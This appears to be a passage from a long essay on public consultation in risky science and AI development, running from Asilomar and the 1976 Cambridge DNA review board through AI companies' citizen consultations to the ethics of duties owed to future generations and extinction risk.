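In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack was alarmed at the thought of a tumour virus's genes in a microbe that lives in the human gut. Other biologists came to share such worries, and in 1974 they stopped some of their own experiments. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar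 and agreed on terms for starting again.

They deserve credit for stopping before anyone was harmed, and they knew more about the experiments than anybody else. But they were deciding how much risk the public should bear from work they wanted to do, which is what Kent later objected to at Brookhaven. Their expertise also had gaps. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. Cobb thinks Meselson would have helped the others understand the danger of such weapons.

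The agreement did not satisfy everyone outside the profession. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court.

### A lay board in Cambridge

One of those arguments broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Harvard wanted to convert a laboratory for genetic research at P3, the second strictest of four levels of containment. Some of its biologists objected, a local newspaper ran an alarming cover story, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, called public hearings. Residents stood outside with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In a recording transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

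According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months. It later extended the halt by three more months, and it asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan explained how he chose the members in a letter that the City of Cambridge (1976) received that August. He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the danger and few of them had open minds. He picked local residents instead. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* reports that they included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. They came from different parts of the city,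 but one official chose them rather than drawing them at random.

The board had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans, but its role was only to advise the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously advised the city to let the research go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the national ones.

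The council made almost all of their recommendations law the next month. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The rules excluded experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and created a permanent committee to oversee the rest. The National Library of Medicine notes that, unlike the national guidelines, the city's rules also required safety training for laboratory workers and put representatives of the technicians on the universities' review boards. This was a real gain, because technicians were among the people most exposed to any accident.

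In a 50-year retrospective, Cambridge Day reported that eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws on DNA research. The Cambridge committee still exists, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits in the city. The research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere, though this may be more because the risk was low than because of the board's work.

The board probably had so much influence because the experiments had stopped while it worked. Scientists therefore needed an answer as much as the residents did, and an elected council was ready to act on it. The Harvard Crimson reported that Meselson and the biologist George Wald, who disagreed about the research, both praised the members' work.

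But the board's task was narrow. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who took part in the debate, remembers people who thought that moving genes between species violated God's law, an objection that stricter laboratory safety rules could not resolve. George Church, who worked on the early experiments, complains that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and left out deliberate misuse. Cobb suggests that the scientists at Asilomar ignored misuse too. The city's rules also applied only in Cambridge, though a dangerous microbe could have spread anywhere.

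### Juries on genome editing

Later organisers turned this kind of inquiry into a standard method. In a citizens' jury, or a larger citizens' assembly, non-experts spend several days questioning specialists and debating with each other before making recommendations. Researchers in Australia and Britain have used juries to discuss editing human embryos, which can change the DNA of all of a person's descendants. The issue was already urgent because the scientist He Jiankui had announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos, and three children were born as a result.

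Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues organised a jury in Australia to consider the conditions under which human genome editing might be acceptable, and their paper *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* (2023) draws partly on it. According to the interim report, quoted in *Genome Editing* (2021), 23 Australians met in Canberra for four days in June 2021 and agreed on twelve recommendations. The University of Canberra, which helped to run the jury, reports that the national gene technology regulator and the main medical research agency received the jurors' report well, though this is much less than the Cambridge board got from its council.

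The British jury met for four days in September 2022. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the organisers advertised through patient groups, received 95 eligible applications and selected people partly at random. The 21 who took part all had personal experience of genetic disease, because the organisers wanted to know whether patients were pressing for a change in the law. Choosing only such people is defensible if those with more at stake should have more say, but it means that the jury could not speak for the British public.

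The organisers asked whether there were "any circumstances" in which the British government should consider changing the law to let doctors edit embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. Seventeen jurors said yes and four said no. Their 15 recommendations included allowing editing only where no alternative exists and protecting edited people from discrimination by insurers.

The organisers told the jurors to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate. This left more time for ethics, but it removed the question of how much risk of an editing mistake parents may take on a child's behalf.

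Curato, Parry and van Dijk observed the jury as independent evaluators and published their findings in *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (2023). Most jurors felt able to contribute, but some from ethnic minorities struggled to interest the others in unequal access to health care. One of them put blue sticky notes on every draft recommendation that ignored diversity. The jurors eventually agreed that diversity should be part of every recommendation.

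The jury seems to have had little effect on policy. Its organisers promised a briefing for policymakers, but in September 2024 the blog post *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* complained that the briefing was still unavailable and that nobody knew whether the results had reached anyone in government.

### How the question changes the answer

The British jury also shows how much wording matters. Wellcome Connecting Science reports that jurors voted 17 to 4 for considering a change in the law. Curato and colleagues write that all 21 thought the government should consider *debating* a change, although a minority did not want the debate yet. The two reports can both be true. The jurors were also asked about "any circumstances", so someone who would allow editing for a single fatal disease had to vote the same way as someone who would allow it for hundreds of conditions.

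Surveys reach far more people than a jury can, but respondents have no time to learn about the subject, so the wording of the questions probably matters even more. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, cites American polls on AI from 2024. The most common feelings were caution and concern, and a majority had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. These polls are good evidence of distrust, at least before the public alarm of September 2026. They do not show whether Americans want anyone to build superhuman AI, since people can distrust the companies developing a technology and still want it built.

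Asking people directly would not remove the difficulty. A person could easily say in one survey that companies should wait to build superhuman AI until somebody has proved it safe, and in another that the country should not give up an AI that could cure cancer. Hardly any technology can be "proved safe" either. Vellucci wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" before he would vote for DNA research, and under that standard Cambridge would have no biotech companies.

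To learn what risk people would accept, a survey would have to name a probability, a benefit and the alternatives, including a slower route to the same benefit. Even then, more people might accept a 99% chance of survival than a 1% chance of extinction, although these are the same gamble. Similarly, if a survey asks who should decide and offers only companies and the government as choices, nobody can answer that they want an international body or a vote.

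### Companies consult the public

When AI companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked how AI should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers were choosing the values of AI models with little public input. It ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what principles the public would write.

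Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, responded to the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could vote on proposed rules or add their own on a website called Polis. Some proposals contradicted each other. For example, one put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

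*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment. The team turned the public's statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. According to Anthropic, the team also trained a second small model on the company's own constitution for comparison. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) judges that the public's model performed as well as the company's or better, but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants liked would govern everyone else.

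The two small models were for research, but one principle from the experiment, encouraging respect for disability rights, reached a product when Anthropic added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company remained free to change the constitution again, and in January 2026 it published a new one that explains how Claude should behave in much more detail than the old list of principles (Fortune, 2026).

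The Odyssean Institute thinks the participants knew too little about AI. It quotes contributions such as "AI should be more convenient", which nobody could use as a training principle, and it blames the organisers for not explaining enough. This is a fair criticism of the method. A thousand people voting on a website represent the country better than 21 people in a room, but they learn much less. If one person in ten holds some view, the chance that a random jury of 21 includes nobody who holds it is:

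0.9²¹ ≈ 11%

With 1,000 people the chance is practically zero.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams around the world to test ways of finding out what the public wants from AI. Their methods ranged from surveys with a period of discussion to having communities look for faults in a model. The programme therefore produced methods for consulting people more than decisions made by them. The Odyssean Institute objects that the teams could only advise, and that their work was not connected to OpenAI's decisions about what to release.

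Meta, which owns Facebook, has held Community Forums on AI that it intended to be representative of the public. The forums' conclusions inform Meta's policies and products but do not bind the company. None of the three companies let participants decide whether it should build more powerful models.

### How much power changed hands

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for comparing such exercises, which they call the Democracy Levels. It measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a new AI model, the levels would look like this:

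- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** A citizens' panel gives advice when the company chooses to ask, on a question that the company has chosen.
- **Level 2:** The panel writes rules for the release that apply by default. The company can change or veto them only by a procedure, or on grounds, that it fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The company has no veto, as long as the rules are legal, feasible and within the panel's remit.
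- **Level 4:** Such a panel also meets automatically, for example whenever a new model is ready for release.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use panels, and they check one another's power.

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at Level 1, and say Collective Constitutional AI arguably belongs there too. If Anthropic had announced in advance how it would decide whether to accept the public's principles, the experiment could have reached Level 2, and a binding promise to adopt them would have made it Level 3. OpenAI's grants are also Level 1 at most, since the teams only gave advice.

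Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of appointed experts, has more power than the forums meant to represent Meta's users, which only advise the company. The board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up are binding, which Ovadya and colleagues count as Level 4. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if someone can manipulate the process. They would also check whether the organisation can carry out the result and whether the public trusts the process. They think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision greatly affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out. One of their examples is deciding what safety standard a more capable model must meet before release.

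The Cambridge board was formally at Level 1, yet nearly everything it recommended became law. An elected council has more reason than a company to follow Level 1 advice, because voters can punish councillors who ignore it. The levels measure formal power, so they are most useful for judging an organisation that answers to nobody else.

### The ability to object

Even a binding panel can make mistakes or overlook people. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public therefore also needs contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have those in charge respond. Citizens can already challenge governments through courts and ombudsmen. Cohen and Suzor think that the public could challenge AI companies effectively only under three conditions:

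- People with a shared complaint need the means to organise, including money and time.
- Power has to be divided, so that someone other than the decision-maker can hear the complaint.
- People need information that does not come only from the company, for instance from independent audits.

Juries and forums encourage people to agree, which can hide that some people gave up or were never included. Contestability gives those people another chance. The juror with the sticky notes was contesting the draft from inside the process, but people outside it have fewer options. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, much as residents of Chandler had slashed the tyres. Cohen and Suzor don't want to turn all protest into official procedure, but they point out that objecting is harder on people when no procedure exists.

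Most challenges come after a decision, when someone has already been harmed. That works for a biased hiring program, which a court can order a company to fix, but not for extinction. When a technology carries that risk, a challenge would have to be able to delay its release until someone independent had heard the case. The Cambridge council's halt on experiments worked in roughly this way.

### Signs that a consultation is for show

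The most likely failure is that the organisers leave out the main question. People helping to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot" have no chance to say that they would prefer no chatbot. A simple test of a consultation is whether "don't build it" is one of the possible answers. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews in which people working on commercial AI described quick consultations on narrow questions, with little public involvement in deciding which problems to work on.

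It is also a bad sign if nobody has said beforehand what will happen to the result. The organisation can adopt the suggestions it likes and ignore the rest, and outsiders can't easily tell which it dropped. Sherry Arnstein, whose work on citizen participation Cohen and Suzor quote, warned that consultation allows "powerholders to claim that all sides were considered" while nothing changes.

Unrepresentative samples are easier to spot because organisers usually publish how they recruited participants. A sample can still represent the wrong population. Anthropic's 1,000 participants resembled American adults quite well, but a farmer in Malawi had no chance of being included, even though a dangerous model would put the farmer at the same risk.

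Finally, a consultation can come too late. Harvard had not yet converted its laboratory when Cambridge held its hearings, so the city could still refuse. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a model and announced a release date, its managers have strong reasons to treat any objection as a request for small changes. A sceptic should ask what the organisation would have to cancel if the people consulted said no.

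### What advice can achieve

Many consultations fail at least one of these tests, but some people go too far in concluding that they are public relations. Cambridge's technicians got seats on the review boards, and a principle about disability reached a commercial AI model. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Schneider, Siddarth and Stein argue that a company's leaders make better decisions when they hear from a wider range of people, because what the market rewards often differs from what is good for society. Siddarth and Stein work for the project, which helped to run Anthropic's experiment, so they have an interest in the method. Their argument is still plausible, especially for questions about how an AI model should treat people unlike those who built it.

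Ovadya and colleagues add that organisations have to learn how to share power, and that trying to do too much at once can backfire. They also argue against leaving the whole matter to governments, because companies can act faster than legislatures, some governments are not democratic, and the risks cross borders. These are good reasons for companies to start now, but weaker reasons for letting them choose how far to go, since a company can stay at Level 1 for as long as it likes.

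A well-run panel might persuade an AI company to add a safety test, but the company would still be deciding for everyone.

Schneider, Siddarth and Stein therefore suggest ways to give outsiders some actual power. A council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on the company's board. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", a special share that would let it pull an emergency brake if the company violated its mission in specified ways. The brake would be most useful if releasing a model above an agreed level of risk counted as a violation, and if the company could not choose who held the share.

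## Weighing the interests of people not yet born

A company could give a golden share to an organisation that speaks for the public, and the public could complain if that organisation let it down. People downwind of the Trinity test waited almost 80 years for compensation, but the government that owed it to them still existed and they could lobby it. People who will be born in 2150 can't object to a decision taken today until everyone who took it is dead. They can't vote on a technology, bargain over its terms, consent to its risks or retaliate against those who imposed them.

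*Why we need future generations* describes a lack of reciprocity between generations, because people alive now can gain at the expense of later people without risk of sanction. Some philosophers think of justice as cooperation for mutual advantage, and on that theory the living might owe the unborn nothing. That seems a better reason to doubt the theory than to ignore the unborn, because the theory would also exclude anyone too weak to retaliate.

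### Why each generation passes costs on

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, calls the resulting temptation intergenerational buck-passing. In *Protecting future generations* he argues that the living can impose burdens that future people ought not to bear, and are plausibly doing so with climate change and nuclear protection.

In his deliberately simple model, generations do not overlap, and each cares only about what happens in its own time. Some projects bring immediate benefits and burdens much later, while others cost money now and bring benefits much later. Each generation therefore has a reason to choose the first kind and neglect the second.

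Suppose that a type of reactor is worth 10 to the generation that builds it and costs the next generation 30 to clean up. If every generation builds one, the first gains 10 and each later generation ends up with:

10 − 30 = −20

Every generation except the first would be better off if nobody built the reactors. Two neighbours in a similar position could make a deal, and one could punish the other for breaking it. But the first generation would have to give up 10 and get nothing back, and nobody can force it to. The second generation loses the 30 whatever it does, so it too gains by building.

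Real generations overlap and most people care about their grandchildren, which gives future people some protection against harms that arrive within perhaps a century, but much less against harms that arrive in 300 years. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, also warned of moral corruption. People who benefit from passing harms on to later generations are easily persuaded by weak arguments for doing so, such as that nobody should act until every uncertainty is gone.

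### Jonas's duty to keep humanity going

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought traditional ethics was not designed to deal with effects on people not yet born. A rule like "love thy neighbour" deals with people close at hand, because until recently people could do little that would affect anyone centuries later. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) proposed a new rule for an age of powerful technology: the effects of our actions should be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

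As far as we know, humans are the only beings who can take responsibility for their actions. Jonas thinks such beings ought to continue to exist, so the living have a duty to make sure they do. He does not base this duty on the rights of the unborn or on anything they could do for us in return.

His view implies that nobody may ever risk humanity's existence. Taken literally, this is too strict, because it would rule out even the tiny risk in crossing a street. It also gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of extinction, as when a dangerous technology might protect people from an even greater danger. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that ordinary benefits, such as more convenient products or faster economic growth, can't justify a serious gamble with humanity's survival.

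### The non-identity problem

Jonas's approach avoids a difficulty with the usual objection to leaving dangerous waste for future generations. Most people who object would say that the waste harms the people who will live then, but the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that this claim is hard to defend.

Suppose a government has to store the waste from its nuclear reactors. It can bury the waste deep underground, or leave it in shallow pits and use the savings to cut electricity prices. It chooses the pits. Three hundred years later they leak, and a woman called Dana, who lives nearby, dies of cancer at 50. She had a good life until then. It seems obvious that the government wronged her, but consider the following steps:

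1. Cheap electricity changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children.
2. A child conceived even a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person.
3. These differences spread. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody alive in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different economic policy.
4. If the government had chosen deep storage, Dana would therefore never have existed.
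5. Her life was worth living, so the pits did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
6. If an act can wrong people only by making them worse off, the government did not wrong Dana or anyone else of her time.

This is the non-identity problem. Almost everyone thinks the government acted wrongly, so either one of the steps in the argument is mistaken or an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off.

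In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö accepts the argument and concludes that major political decisions hardly affect people in the distant future, in the ordinary sense of "affect". Audiences often objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not living beside leaking waste. Tännsjö answers that anyone among them whose life is worth living has to be glad that the government chose the pits. He still thinks the choice may be wrong, but not because of what it does to them.

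The problem doesn't arise for every harm to future people. Tännsjö mentions someone who hides a can of poisoned food that kills a person many generations later. Hiding the can need not change who is born, so this is an ordinary killing with a long delay. The problem also doesn't apply to people who are already alive. A baby born this year could easily live until 2100, and if a technology is likely to do its damage within the next few decades, most of its victims already exist and can be made worse off by it.

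### How the government could still be in the wrong

One reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. If the government had chosen deep storage, other people would have lived in Dana's place, and they would have lived to 80 instead of 50. This appeal to impersonal value simply explains what is wrong with the pits when both policies lead to the same number of people. It is harder to apply when the numbers differ, because we must then compare a small population of very happy people with a larger one of less happy people.

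A different reply appeals to rights. The philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is black. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The airline saved his life by accident, but it still violated his rights. Similarly, Dana may have a right not to be poisoned, and owing her existence to the pits doesn't cancel it. The analogy is imperfect because the airline could have respected the man's right by selling him a ticket, whereas the government could have avoided violating Dana's right only by making choices that led to her never being born. She might also say she would gladly give up the right in exchange for her life. But the government could not have known that, and people can normally still complain about a wrong even if they are glad of one of its consequences.

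Lukas Meyer and others argue instead that we harm people if we cause them to exist below some threshold for a decent standard of living, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This gives Dana a complaint if a decent life includes a reasonable chance of reaching old age. But someone has to decide where the threshold lies. And by this test, a government that kept everyone just above it would have done nothing wrong, even if a slightly more expensive policy would have led to far better lives.

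A decision-maker can accept all three replies, and each can explain why the pits are wrong. The replies differ when a technology would leave future people fairly well off but much worse off than the people who would otherwise have existed. In that case, impersonal value seems to explain the most.

### Why extinction is different

If a technology kills everyone, Dana will never exist. No one will be alive in 2300 to be ill, poor or below any threshold. The people killed have an overwhelming complaint, but later generations have none because they will never exist. So is extinction bad for any reason other than the deaths?

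Philosophers who study extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. According to equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last people lived out comfortable lives. The contractualist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about whether extinction is wrong, arguing that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it if the principle did not harm existing people against their will.

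According to further-loss views, the empty future is an additional loss. Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population of eight billion, the deaths would be:

99%: 7.92 billion

100%: 8 billion

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. The first war would kill 99 times as many people as the additional number killed in the second. Parfit still thought that going from the first war to the second would be much worse than going from peace to the first, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and might have descendants for millions of years. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

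Extinction could be a loss for reasons other than the future happiness it would prevent. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and that singing, jokes, friendship and family celebrations would all end with us. Others point to unfinished projects, such as understanding the universe or achieving world peace. People who hold an equivalence view can also accept some of this badness, because the last generation might know that everything was about to end, and that knowledge could make its despair worse than in any other disaster.

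A smaller group of philosophers thinks a world without people would be better because it would contain no human suffering. Most of them, including David Benatar, oppose killing anyone to bring that about, so they too would condemn a technology that threatened to kill everyone.

In practice nearly everybody agrees that it would be terrible to kill eight billion people. The disagreement matters more when preventing extinction has a cost. Suppose a new AI model would save ten million lives a year, and waiting a year to test it would slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive would think the delay worthwhile if it reduced the risk by at least:

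10,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800

To include the future, we need an estimate of how many people it might contain. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a stable population, with an average lifetime of a century, about 500 trillion people were still to come. If losing each of those lives counted as much as a death, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by:

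10,000,000 ÷ 500,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 50 million

Two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree by a factor of more than 60,000 about how much a year's delay must improve safety to be justified.

### Longtermism and people who may never exist

Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do. They argue that future people matter as much as present people, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that we can affect whether they exist, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would do more good than almost anything else. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be far from the worst thing about human extinction.

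Kent's rough count of future lives was 200 times Sagan's, and some longtermists imagine at least 10⁵⁸ digital people living in computer simulations. With numbers that large, the calculation has the same problem with tiny probabilities and vast losses that made Pascal's mugging absurd. A more basic objection is that one can agree that future people matter as much as we do once they exist without agreeing that it is good to create more of them. Couples who decide against a third child, for example, don't usually think they have deprived someone of a life.

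Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* develops this into an argument about charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Ex ante contractualists let one strong claim outweigh any number of much weaker ones, as in the case of Gareth, the trapped miner.

Any particular possible child has almost no claim on us, because that child has almost no chance of existing. Rethink Priorities notes that a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, which makes 700 million billion possible combinations even for one known couple. A child who is likely to catch malaria has a much stronger claim.

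This is a good answer to the claim that every possible person is owed a life, but it goes too far if it also covers people like Dana. Before the government chose the pits, the chance that she in particular would exist was just as tiny, yet somebody was practically certain to be living there. Contractualists can avoid the problem by considering the standpoint of whoever lives near the pits in 300 years, without asking who that will be. That person could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the leak. After an extinction, there will be nobody with a corresponding standpoint, so contractualists can condemn poisoning future people more easily than preventing them from existing.

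Rethink Priorities also concedes that the claims of living people alone could require contractualists to put reducing extinction risk from AI ahead of buying mosquito nets. This would hold if extinction within those people's lifetimes is likely enough and someone can reduce the risk by enough. The concession matters even more for decision-makers than for donors, because a company that releases a dangerous model creates the danger itself, whereas a donor who buys nets instead of funding asteroid research does not create the risk from asteroids. The eight billion people now alive have a complaint against such a company, whatever one thinks about the unborn.

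### Decision-makers with unusual values

Concern for the future can also make a gamble look more attractive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans while using fewer resources, total utilitarianism would imply giving them nearly all resources. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which such beings get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest.

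Some longtermists use "humanity" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even artificial ones. If such AIs killed every human and then flourished, humanity in this sense would have survived. Two people who promise to prevent human extinction could therefore have very different futures in mind.

A little arithmetic shows the danger. Suppose someone believes that a future with 10⁵⁸ happy digital people is possible, and that killing everyone alive would raise its probability by one in 10⁴⁰. The expected gain is:

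10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives

That is a billion billion, far more than the eight billion killed. Hardly anyone would act on this calculation, but someone who took the theory literally would have to explain what was wrong with it.

The evidence that people in charge think this way is weaker. AI Frontiers relies partly on a guess by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. The commentary also lists marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many longtermists. Such ties are poor evidence of what someone would do with a dangerous AI model. The commentary admits that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction,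 and longtermists have spent years warning about it. The same large numbers could justify a reckless gamble, but they more often justify caution, as in the example of the year's delay.

Better evidence comes from people who have stated such views openly. When asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humans were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK." Sutton is entitled to that opinion, but it would be wrong for anyone to act on it on behalf of eight billion people who disagree. The same goes for any other disputed moral theory.

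AI Frontiers suggests that the American government could one day block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. A government that screened engineers for their moral philosophy would be alarming too. Ensuring that no single person can decide the matter by their own philosophy would be simpler, and would also guard against leaders who care only about money.

### Speaking for the unborn

Gregory Kavka, Virginia Warren and Andrew Dobson have proposed reserving seats in parliament for members who speak for future people. Kavka and Warren point out that lawyers and trustees already look after the interests of unborn heirs. Tännsjö says such representation can't work in politics, because voters who don't exist yet can't hold anybody to account.

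He also asks what the representatives would say. Suppose that policy A leads to ten billion very happy people and policy B to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy parliament chooses, the people who result will be glad of it, since otherwise they would not exist. A representative of whoever ends up existing would therefore approve of either policy.

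Giving representatives to all the possible people doesn't help, because the eleven billion would outvote the ten billion. One could weight the votes by how much each person stands to gain from existing. If a very happy life is worth 80 and a barely tolerable one is worth 1, then in billions:

A: 10 × 80 = 800

B: 11 × 1 = 11

Policy A scores higher than B, but a version of B with a thousand billion people would score 1,000 and beat it. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population of barely tolerable lives would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, accepts it but expects most people won't.

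This shows that nobody can represent possible people by adding up their interests in existing. A representative for the future could still be useful in a less ambitious job, such as asking whether whoever lives near a waste site in 300 years will be safe.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson describes another modest role, which he calls democratic trusteeship. As trustees of the democratic process, present citizens should leave their successors at least as much control over collective decisions as they have themselves. They don't need to guess what future citizens will want. A trustee would object to a technology that locked in one generation's choices, even good ones. This fits Lazar and Pascal's worry that voters who handed government to an AI might never get it back. But trusteeship gives less guidance about harms that leave democracy intact, such as cancer among Dana's neighbours.

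Tännsjö would rely on present voters to look for the morally right answer, in the spirit of Condorcet's jury theorem. But if buck-passing makes the average voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that a larger electorate is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

### Commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Several countries have nevertheless appointed someone to represent people not yet born. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from ministries, comment on bills, and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare his opinion. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

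In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as the country's first commissioner for future generations. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and act against people who were damaging the environment. Under a new constitution, the commissioner became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012, with much less power to act alone.

Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations that they must respond to publicly, but can't overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited both its cost and its environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much difference Howe made.

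The two commissioners who could delay or challenge decisions lost their powers within about five years, while the one who could only advise has outlasted them. Gardiner's account would predict this, since people alive now can abolish any institution that makes them make sacrifices for the future. But these are only three cases, and Hungary's government was weakening other independent bodies at the same time. Putting such a post in a constitution that is hard to amend might protect it, though Hungary's commissioner lost power through a change of constitution.

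### A vote on how much to leave

Researchers can test such arrangements in experiments without waiting a century. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put people into groups of five, with each group representing a generation. A group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

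When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10, which was far too few to sustain the pools. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four had a pool that survived the first, and no pool lasted until the fourth. In another 20 games, the five members voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median (middle) vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

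Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Assume that cooperative people take 10 and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, a single greedy member ruins the pool, so it survives only if all five cooperate:

0.68⁵ ≈ 15%

With a vote, three cooperative members are enough. If people were as generous as before, the chance of having at least three would be about 81%. But people also became more generous, and 88% voted for a fair share, which raises the chance to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that many people are willing to hold back as long as others can't take advantage of them.

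The pools did much worse when the vote bound only three of the five members instead of all of them. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations with full voting and 1.5% with partial voting. The researchers compare partial voting to the Kyoto protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) found that voting still works when people don't know exactly how much they can safely take, which is closer to the situation with most new technologies.

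More recent results suggest that conflict within a generation is a bigger problem than indifference to the future. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of three people with generations of one. In the first generation, 97.8% of people deciding alone left enough for the next, but only 69.9% of those in groups of three took no more than their share. The people in groups apparently expected the others to be greedy. These people were playing for small sums, and the head of a company with a fortune at stake may be less generous, so the results are not a strong argument for letting one person decide.

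Voting also helps only if most voters already care about the future. A selfish majority would simply vote to empty the pool.

### A negotiator for the next group

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tried giving the future a spokesperson. They put 180 Japanese students into groups of three, arranged in chains of five generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. In the first generation, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both options for the next group by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. Over five generations, the totals would be:

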